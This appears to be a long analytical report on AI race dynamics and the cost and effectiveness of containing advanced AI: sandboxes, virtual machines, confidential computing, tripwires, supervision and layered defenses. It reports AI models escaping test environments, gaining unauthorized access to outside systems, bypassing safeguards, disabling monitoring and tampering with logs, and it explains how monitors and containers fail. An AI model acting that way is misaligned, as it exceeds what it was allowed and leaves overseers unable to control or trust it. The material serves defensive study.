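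*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a frontrunner and a laggard country, each of which can race or pause. How much racing helps depends on σ, the uncertainty about which country will win. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by the exponential of (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the safety of a racing country, set at 0.85. Racing therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7 when σ is 0.15, but by only 1.1 when σ is 1.5. A country gains little from dropping its precautions when the result is mostly luck, and the paper concludes that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

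The length of the race matters too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let a population of developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work *k* times as fast as safe ones, so *k* amounts to the overhead of safety, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything. When the prize is close, two thresholds decide what happens:

- All developers together do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. Going *k* times as fast isn't worth it if they keep their winnings less than 1/*k* of the time.
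- Developers end up being safe only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). The bar is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one.

With *k* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams would be better off if everyone developed safely, but none of them do. Han and his co-authors call this range the dilemma zone and think that, in a short race, regulation helps only there.

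For a tenfold overhead, the thresholds are 90% and 97%. Taken literally, the model implies that developers should skip heavy containment unless skipping it would ruin them nine times out of ten. That is bad advice for anyone building a superintelligence, because the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. But it is quite plausible as a prediction of what developers would do.

Safe developers do much better when the prize is far off, because steady income then matters more than coming first, and anyone caught cutting corners loses that income for the round. The developers who prosper either are always safe or start safe and then copy their rival's last move. So the case against heavy containment is strongest when the race is short, and people disagree about whether the race to develop AI is.

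*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low and voluntarily keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either can happen.

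Suppose racing would make profits grow by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety would allow 10%. Two firms that start level with safety both do better by pacing if racing carries a steady disaster rate of more than 10% a year. They may still race above that rate, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But pacing can work even if each firm cares only about its shareholders, which is much more encouraging than the 2013 result.

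Restraint depends on the firms being able to watch each other. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This is nearly the opposite of the curse of too much information. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so they can use what they know only to decide when to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can also use it to respond to a rival that abandons restraint. AI companies watch each other for years and change their plans often, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point.

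There is also a little evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their unsafe choices raised the chance of one, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

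Players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A test of players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. They also tended to be more reckless when they were behind, although that result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

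The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results. The players were also risking their own winnings in a short game, which is very different from deciding whether to contain an AI.

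## How developers have treated costly safety measures

The second premise of the argument from competition is that competing teams will not accept the burdens of strong containment. Real developers' decisions are better evidence about this premise than games or models are, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, but by the end of the year both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work anyway.

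### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Once a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place or pause.

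Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the 2013 race model, too, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.
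- Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's example was RAND's highest security level, which probably requires government help.

The third reason fits the premise best. Even a company with no rivals would have had the first problem, because it still would not have known whether its model was dangerous enough to justify a pause.

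In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says that it did this alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true of later levels. Its new policy therefore has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry.

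The pledge was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors," and the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still includes it.

Other developers have made similar reservations. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether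 other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under the race model, deciding case by case whether to pause would also give a company's rivals much less reason to slow down than a firm promise would.

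### No heavy scheme in use

No major developer has announced that it runs a frontier model in encrypted form, limits it to a few bits of output, or keeps it in a sealed and remote site. This is weak evidence that competing developers would not adopt such measures for a superintelligence, because no developer claims to have one, and a company has little reason to pay for such strong containment until it does.

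The evidence would be stronger if developers had already reached AGI, since Babcock and colleagues wanted containers for testing systems at that level. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If he was right, OpenAI tested an AGI in containers much lighter than the heavy schemes.

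OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to those schemes by training its frontier models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, which lets a model practise browsing without reaching a live site. The model still has a browser and can run code, but it can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorized. OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or most evaluations.

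MIRI had predicted in its slides that AGI researchers would find working offline too inconvenient. OpenAI addressed this by copying in the part of the internet that the work needed. This should be far less of a burden than making staff carry files across an air gap, but it is a weaker barrier. OpenAI plans to allow broader access again once its other safeguards justify it.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal the model weights and the company's technology, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Some measures that protect against theft also protect against escape, but Anthropic did not present the clusters as a way to contain a superintelligence.

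### The pauses of 2026

Most of the evidence that developers will adopt costly safety measures dates from after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

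On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further delays on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

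The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Holding back those runs therefore delayed later products rather than the Astra launch, even though the largest run restarted on August 28, six days before Astra's release. OpenAI says that it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, after eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its containers and fixed the flaws they found.

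Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had restarted training three weeks earlier, without waiting for outside confirmation that the fixes worked.

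OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until it met the company's safety standards. Unlike a pause in training, this decision meant giving up income from a model the company had already paid to build.

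Some of the new requirements have no end date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company concedes it cannot yet make this documentation as rigorous as its equivalents in aviation or nuclear power, and says its new requirements slow model releases.

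Anthropic took similar steps. On August 31, it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October, after finding more cases of its models bypassing safeguards, it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

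Anthropic's largest delay came in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and "the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

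According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had also held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. That view would be reasonable if every developer delayed its models whenever they were dangerous, but a company that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to do so. Meta's decision to wait in one case doesn't show that every developer will wait when it matters.

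### What the delays cost

OpenAI says its security work came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research, but the available figures are small compared with those for heavy containment. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, an overhead of about 1.2 times, though this varies considerably between tasks. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By comparison, encrypting a $100 million training run at TurboFHE's overhead would cost about $2 trillion.

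The delays can also be compared directly. If containment makes a piece of work take *k* times as long, it adds *D* days to work that would otherwise take *D*/(*k* − 1) days.

| Delay | Length | Work it would pay for at 10 times the time | Work it would pay for at 20,000 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.2 days | 48 seconds |
| OpenAI's earlier training pause | 14 days | 1.6 days | 1 minute |
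| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | at least 4.7 days | at least 3 minutes |

So Anthropic accepted a delay long enough for nearly five days of work at the upper limit of medium containment. The same delay would allow only a few minutes of work in encrypted form, and hiding the model itself would slow the work further.

OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and the company kept doing other work during both. During the first, it continued smaller training runs, other research and customer product work. Anthropic's delay did not affect the models it was already selling. Heavy containment of a product would be much harder to absorb because the burden would last as long as the company used the container.

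The delays are evidence against the most extreme form of the race model, in which competing teams take no precautions once safety becomes burdensome enough. Companies with close rivals gave up weeks of work and held back at least one model they could have sold. But these burdens were moderate, and Babcock and colleagues predicted only that competing teams would reject severe ones.

### Why the companies paused

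Fear of lawsuits is an obvious explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Its models had harmed another company, and a later review led it to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen one in July.

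Liability explains Anthropic's pretraining delay less well, because no particular incident prompted it. But Anthropic had disclosed several incidents of its own since July, some involving government websites, and it might have wanted to avoid another for legal reasons.

Reputation and politics may have mattered too. Amodei announced the six-week delay along with proposals for new laws. On the same day, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common safety standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that wants industry-wide rules is more persuasive if it has already shown some restraint. This doesn't establish that either company paused for this reason, since a company that paused out of real concern would probably mention the pause in the same way.

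A comfortable lead could also make a delay easier to accept. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly all of the seven weeks that a leader typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index, but it is short enough for the company to remain in contention afterwards.

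A developer also loses less by delaying when its rivals delay too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it acted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It therefore could not have counted on its rivals to slow down too.

Some of these measures also have commercial benefits that offset part of their cost. For example, Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which it would want to keep from competitors even if its models were harmless.

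The best evidence that developers are concerned about the dangers of their models is that GPT-6.1 Astra remains unreleased and that Anthropic chose to wait in November without a new incident. Neither is conclusive, because fear of a lawsuit would also lead a company to hold a model back. The motive matters because fear of lawsuits or bad publicity should be strongest just after a visible accident and may fade once people stop paying attention. A container for a superintelligence has to be ready before the first serious accident, since there may be no chance to improve it afterwards. Anthropic's delay comes closest to acting that early, though it followed months of smaller accidents.

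### Whether anyone asked for containment

Developers may also have neglected containment because few people asked them for it. On one account, people concerned about AI safety argued about boxing until Yudkowsky's AI-box games in the early 2000s, then mostly turned to alignment. A participant in an online discussion recalled that nobody afterwards pressed companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to keep their systems in a box. OpenAI had by then experimented with giving a model web access. The participant thought an organized demand for boxing could have pressured the company to stop, or at least to explain what prevented the model from getting out.

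The games were a poor reason to give up on containment, and the participant remembered them as more one-sided than they were. Yudkowsky had a better reason, because he expected AI to improve so quickly that people would have little experience with weak systems before they faced one that no box could hold, in which case light containment would be of little use.

Another participant rejected this history, replying that people broadly agreed boxing could not hold a steadily improving AI for long, but had never agreed that it was useless in the meantime. The participant said that boxing, done well, might gain a few months or even years, and that keeping AIs off the internet seemed quite reasonable. Somebody else argued that a container might handicap a stronger opponent enough to matter, as removing pieces does in chess. Even without its queen, the program Stockfish would beat him every time,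 but he could usually win if it also gave up its rooks.

The published research partly supports the second view. Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong, Babcock and their colleagues all wrote about containment between 2009 and 2017, well after researchers had supposedly moved on from it. But these few papers could have kept appearing even if nobody was asking companies to act on them.

The attack on Hugging Face created a demand for containment that years of discussion had not. Within about three months, OpenAI had taken its frontier training offline and Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. Developers would be expected to resist such demands if the burden of these measures had been their main objection, so they seem to have neglected these less burdensome forms of containment mainly because nobody demanded them. However, the attack also showed the companies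 a danger that they may have underestimated.

Lack of demand is a weaker explanation for why developers neglected heavy containment, which none of them announced even after the attack. But if Christiano was right about why nobody had looked for a cheaper cryptographic box, lack of demand is also one reason heavy containment is still so expensive.

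## Cheaper containment and how much risk it removes

The containment developers use is mostly ordinary computer security. In 2016, *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended building containers by layering existing tools, because no single tool was good enough. Those tools have since become faster, and several companies have adapted them for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using online services.

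An agent usually runs on two computers. The first runs the model on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and produces text. The second, a more ordinary computer, carries out any commands in that text. Most cheap containment measures apply to the second computer. They limit what the model can do with its tools, but the software that runs the model needs its own container.

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

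A process sandbox makes the operating system refuse most of what a program could normally do. It might let the program read one folder, write to another and open nothing else. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* describe a strict version on Linux called seccomp, under which a program permanently restricts itself to reading, writing and closing files it already has open.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, measured the slowdown from a Linux sandbox they built for AI agents. The sandbox added about five milliseconds to the start of each command and did not measurably slow a database. Under Docker, a popular tool for running programs in isolation, the same command took about 44 times as long as in the sandbox, and the database ran at 76% of its normal speed. For an agent that runs thirty commands a minute, the sandbox would add 0.15 seconds of delay each minute, and Docker would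 add about eight seconds.

Programs running in either tool share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so one kernel bug may let a program out. Wang and Zheng do not claim to protect against such bugs.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which is itself an ordinary program, between the contained program and the real kernel. In a healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, this added two to five milliseconds to each new connection and made reading files 20% to 40% slower. The AI model took at least half a second to respond, so the delay hardly mattered. But *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system, includes a memory-heavy test that took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. For work like that, gVisor costs more than medium containment allows.

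A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. A program that took over that operating system would still have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, a tool for running small virtual machines, can start one in a few hundred milliseconds or less.

According to Babcock's slides, GPUs work poorly with virtual machines, partly because their drivers contain millions of lines of code. The usual solution is passthrough, which gives one virtual machine direct use of the physical chip. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training took 13% longer on average with passthrough, and that recent models on fast new hardware slowed down more, but *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports nearly full speed on eight A100s after careful tuning. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) notes that passthrough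 also ties each GPU to a single virtual machine, so the chip may sit idle when that machine has nothing to do.

### Resetting the machine

Passthrough also makes a secure reset harder, because the contained system can reach the hardware directly. Deleting a virtual machine and starting a fresh copy takes seconds at most, but it doesn't remove anything the system has left in the chips. Babcock's slides mention Jellyfish, malware that runs on a GPU and survives a restart if the power stays on. *The AGI Containment Problem* therefore says that an AGI should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware, the built-in software of a device.

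A developer who can't rule that out has to switch the machine off, reload its firmware from a trusted copy and check the result. If this takes ten minutes, it adds about 1% to a 16-hour run but makes a one-minute test take eleven times as long. A team might reasonably replace the virtual machine after every test and reset the hardware once a day, accepting that anything hidden in the hardware could affect the rest of that day's tests.

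### Network filters and limited credentials

A network filter lets a system contact only the destinations on a list. In Wang and Zheng's sandbox, a simple filter added no measurable delay. Checking the destination of every message added about 35 millionths of a second to each exchange. Agents mostly use the network to call AI models, which take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to reply.

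A good list of allowed destinations takes more effort to write. An agent that writes software has to download other people's code, and every allowed destination is a possible way out. A filter that checks only a computer's address may allow more than its owner intended, since many services can share one address. Developers can write narrower rules that allow only particular pages or actions, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

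Credentials need limits too, since an agent that holds a password can do whatever the password permits. A safer design keeps the password outside the container. The agent sends its request to a separate program, the supervisor, which checks the request, adds the password and sends it on. The agent never has the password, so it can't copy it.

It is unclear how common this is. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system of this kind, says that none of the existing agent sandboxes it lists, including Nvidia's OpenShell, does this as shipped. But *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell's supervisor as adding the credentials itself.

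A supervisor is useless if the agent can take it over. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore put the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, with the processor isolating each from the other and from the computer that hosts them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent tries to open a file or a connection.
2. The request goes to the supervisor's machine, which is the agent's only route to storage or the network.
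3. The supervisor checks the request against the user's rules and adds any credentials it needs.
4. The supervisor logs the request. Before opening a new secure web connection, it waits until an outside ledger has stored a record.

If the agent later broke into the supervisor's machine, it could not secretly change the records already in the ledger. This provides much of the accurate logging that Babcock and colleagues require, but the ledger records only the agent's requests, not its private computation.

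The researchers ran twelve test tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Adding the ledger raised it to 95 seconds, 11% more than with none of these protections. The work on the agent's own computer took 33% longer, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the AI model. The researchers measured speed on a small development board that approximates the intended hardware, and they did not test whether a capable agent could break out.

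### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing isolates the two machines from each other. The processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. This is much faster than fully homomorphic encryption because the data is decrypted inside the chip before the calculation.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced performance by 1% to 3% when running a model on Nvidia's B200 chips and by 10% to 13% when training on eight of them. A badly configured system lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests that it benefits from low figures, though they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under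 Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on the older H100 chip. Output fell by 15% for one model and 17.5% for another, so the same work took about 18% and 21% longer.

Both figures are far smaller than the 20,000-fold overhead of TurboFHE, but confidential computing also does much less. It protects a program from the computer it runs on but doesn't protect anything else from the program, as containment must. For example, an AI in a confidential virtual machine with an open internet connection isn't contained. Developers can use confidential computing to protect a supervisor, its logs and its passwords, or to make model weights harder to steal.

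It also requires trust in the chip's design, and it leaves side channels open. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with the host could still send signals through timing or shared hardware. To reduce such leaks, Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling tools, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a program is slow.

### Tripwires

Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires into technical and semantic ones. A technical tripwire checks how a system runs and might halt it if unknown code appears, data in memory becomes corrupt, or the system modifies itself. Engineers can build one without understanding how the AI thinks.

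A semantic tripwire checks what the system is thinking, for example whether it is planning to deceive its developers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design these, because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. Today's language models often write out their reasoning, so another program can search it for signs of a dangerous plan. Such a search is only a rough tripwire, because the written reasoning may not match how the model reaches its decisions.

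The system should not be able to read either kind of tripwire, or it could look for ways around them. A persuasive system might also trigger the alarm deliberately to get a message to people. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an alarm might have to censor the details of what happened.

Most technical tripwires should need little computing, but their false alarms can take a lot of staff time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organization's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Suppose a tripwire caught all six but also stopped one in a hundred harmless runs. Staff would have 1,410 false alarms to investigate, which would take about 350 hours at fifteen minutes each. Somebody would probably turn the tripwire off long before they finished, a danger Babcock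 and colleagues warn about. With one false alarm per 10,000 harmless runs, there would be only about 14, and staff might still take them seriously.

### Supervision, memory and emulation

Independent live supervision means something outside the container watches the system and can stop it. Babcock and colleagues list it as medium containment and want it to be redundant, so that supervision continues if one monitor fails. They also recommend testing the supervision with varied drills. A supervisor who always gets the same drill may learn to recognize that drill rather than real danger.

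People can't read as fast as a large number of agents can act, so an automatic monitor usually has to do most of the checking and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra computing is a rough guide to how much the monitor adds. Having a person investigate only the alerts costs far less than having one read everything, but that person depends on the monitor to flag problems.

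Another medium measure is to stop a system from building up knowledge of its researchers from one run to the next. A system that remembered every session could work out who was tired, who was sympathetic and who skipped the checks. Preventing this is technically simple, because developers can reload the original model and delete everything the system saved. But that also erases what it learned about its work, so a research assistant would start each run knowing nothing about the project. Developers could let it keep notes, but then somebody would have to check them for information about the staff.

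A lighter version of Chalmers's ban on input keeps only sensitive material out of the training data. Babcock and colleagues' examples include personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the system's own software. Excluding such material would be easy for an AI that only plays Super Mario, but much harder for a language model that learns from a large part of the internet. It also conflicts with value learning, which requires information about what people want.

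Nobody knows how much such filtering achieves. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that learning requires a lot of gradual observation. If George is right, hiding information could delay a dangerous system considerably.

Instruction-level emulation is probably the slowest measure in this group. The emulator handles every instruction in software, so it can examine each step and, if it also records the inputs, repeat a run exactly. Malware analysts already work this way. Babcock and colleagues give no figure for the overhead. If emulated code took fifty times as long to run, emulating 1% of a project's work would make the project take 49% longer, while emulating 0.1% would add about 5%. Emulation might be worthwhile for a suspicious program that a model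 had written, but not for the model itself.

### What the measures add up to

The table gives the measured overheads as factors, so 1.1 means that the work takes 10% more time or computing.

| Measure | Work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Running a database | about 1.0 |
| Docker | Running a database | 1.3 |
| gVisor | Reading files in sequence | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Virtual machine with GPU passthrough | Training | 1.13 on average |
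| Confidential computing, B200 | Running a model | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Confidential computing, B200 | Training | 1.10 to 1.13 |
| Confidential computing, H100 | Running a model | 1.18 to 1.21 |
| Separate supervisor and ledger | Agent tasks | 1.11 |
| OpenAI's live monitoring | Running monitored models | about 1.2 |

Except in cases like the memory-heavy gVisor test, these overheads are all far below the tenfold limit for medium containment. But overheads multiply when combined, so a team that trained in virtual machines and added confidential computing might take about 1.28 times as long (1.13 × 1.13). With 26 weeks of work left, a team with a seven-week lead can take only about 1.27 times as long before it loses that lead. It would therefore narrowly lose its lead if it used both for all of its work and made no other adjustment.

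In practice it could avoid this by tuning its virtual machines, as IBM did, or by buying about 28% more chips. It could also leave out confidential computing, since that mainly prevents theft.

### What cheap measures are good for

The weaker systems that Babcock and colleagues had in mind can still cause trouble. An agent may delete the wrong files or contact the wrong server without planning to escape, and a sandbox can block these actions whatever the agent's reasons.

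Cost matters most for a team that might make a breakthrough without noticing, because its containment has to be cheap enough to leave on by default. Suppose one training run in a thousand produces a far more capable system than anyone expected. If nobody can tell in advance which one, the team has to contain all thousand. At a 10% overhead, this costs as much as 100 extra runs. If containment makes each run cost ten times as much, the added cost equals 9,000 extra runs, and a team that expects nothing unusual will not pay that.

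Containers also preserve evidence, and an accurate record of one failure can help developers prevent the next. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring or tampered with logs. In their tests, keeping the record outside the agent's reach made tasks take only about 4% longer, which seems worthwhile for being able to find out what happened.

Most importantly, people use these measures. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon runs customers' programs in Firecracker virtual machines, as do E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for AI agents. Anthropic and Nvidia have also released sandboxing tools. Customers have a selfish reason to want sandboxes, since an agent could delete their files or leak their passwords. A developer that adds a good sandbox may therefore gain customers.

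### Layers and shared causes

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They recommended defense in depth, with several different layers arranged so that a system must break through the inner ones before it can attack the outer ones.

Suppose a container has three layers and each fails against 10% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

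0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of attempts. Now suppose a shared cause defeats all three layers in 5% of attempts. In the other 95%, they still fail together 0.1% of the time. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. The shared cause makes an escape 51 times as likely.

Adding a fourth layer with the same 10% failure rate would lower the total failure rate only from 5.1% to 5.0% if the shared cause defeated that layer too. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the total to 2.6%. So a team that already has three decent layers should look for what they have in common rather than add another. The layers might all run on the same kernel, or the people who set them up might all wrongly believe that the machine is offline.

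*The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock and colleagues, advises combining containment tools from different categories, since tools of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses. This doesn't help if the system can act through its output, for example by persuading an operator to connect a cable, which bypasses all the software layers at once. The paper therefore treats such routes as more critical to defend.

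Containment layers work better with alarms. Suppose a system needs ten tries to find a way through a layer, and each try has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm. It would get through unnoticed about 11% of the time. Without alarms, it can keep trying for as long as it runs, so even a layer that stops nearly every attempt will probably fail eventually.

### What failed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show some of the ways containers fail in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of their developer's own research infrastructure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests in an outside partner's environment and gained unauthorized access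 to three organizations' systems.

A check that takes seconds would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. The test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Before each test, a short program inside the container could have tried to reach an outside computer and stopped the test from starting if it succeeded. A filter that blocked all network traffic by default would also have helped, as long as one of the two companies was clearly responsible for it.

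Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. They were carrying out their assigned exercise on real computers, so the harm didn't require an attempt to escape.

Anthropic also took a long time to notice. The earliest incident was in April, but the company didn't begin its review until July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. It had found all three incidents by the next day. Routine automatic searches of the same records would have been another cheap measure.

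OpenAI's case is harder because its models worked around controls that were in place, so checking that the controls were switched on would not have been enough. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. If staff had investigated those signs and stopped the tests, they might have prevented the attack, and the main downside would have been the delay.

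Live supervision might also have limited the damage. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that its automatic review system, when tested on some of the recorded runs, would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but a monitor also has to raise few false alarms and stop a run in time. Stronger isolation between the tests and the company's other systems would probably have cost more than either measure. None of these measures is heavy containment, though a sealed site would presumably have stopped the attack as well.

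OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Those safeguards are cheap, but they depend on the model's cooperation, and tests of how dangerous a model can be often have to remove them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company evidently doesn't expect containment to work every time, since monitoring and incident response are for detecting problems and reacting to them.

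### Where the protection runs out

A container, especially a weak one, can increase risk if people trust it too much and become careless. Suppose it halves the chance of disaster in each dangerous test, but the team feels safe enough to run three times as many. The total risk is then about 50% higher than with no container. If the container removed 90% of the risk per test, the team would have to run ten times as many tests to cancel the benefit.

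People may also breach the containment themselves. Babcock and colleagues mention employees who might release an AGI for ideological reasons and spies who might undermine the container from outside. Lighter measures at least frustrate researchers less than an air gap does, so researchers have less reason to work around them.

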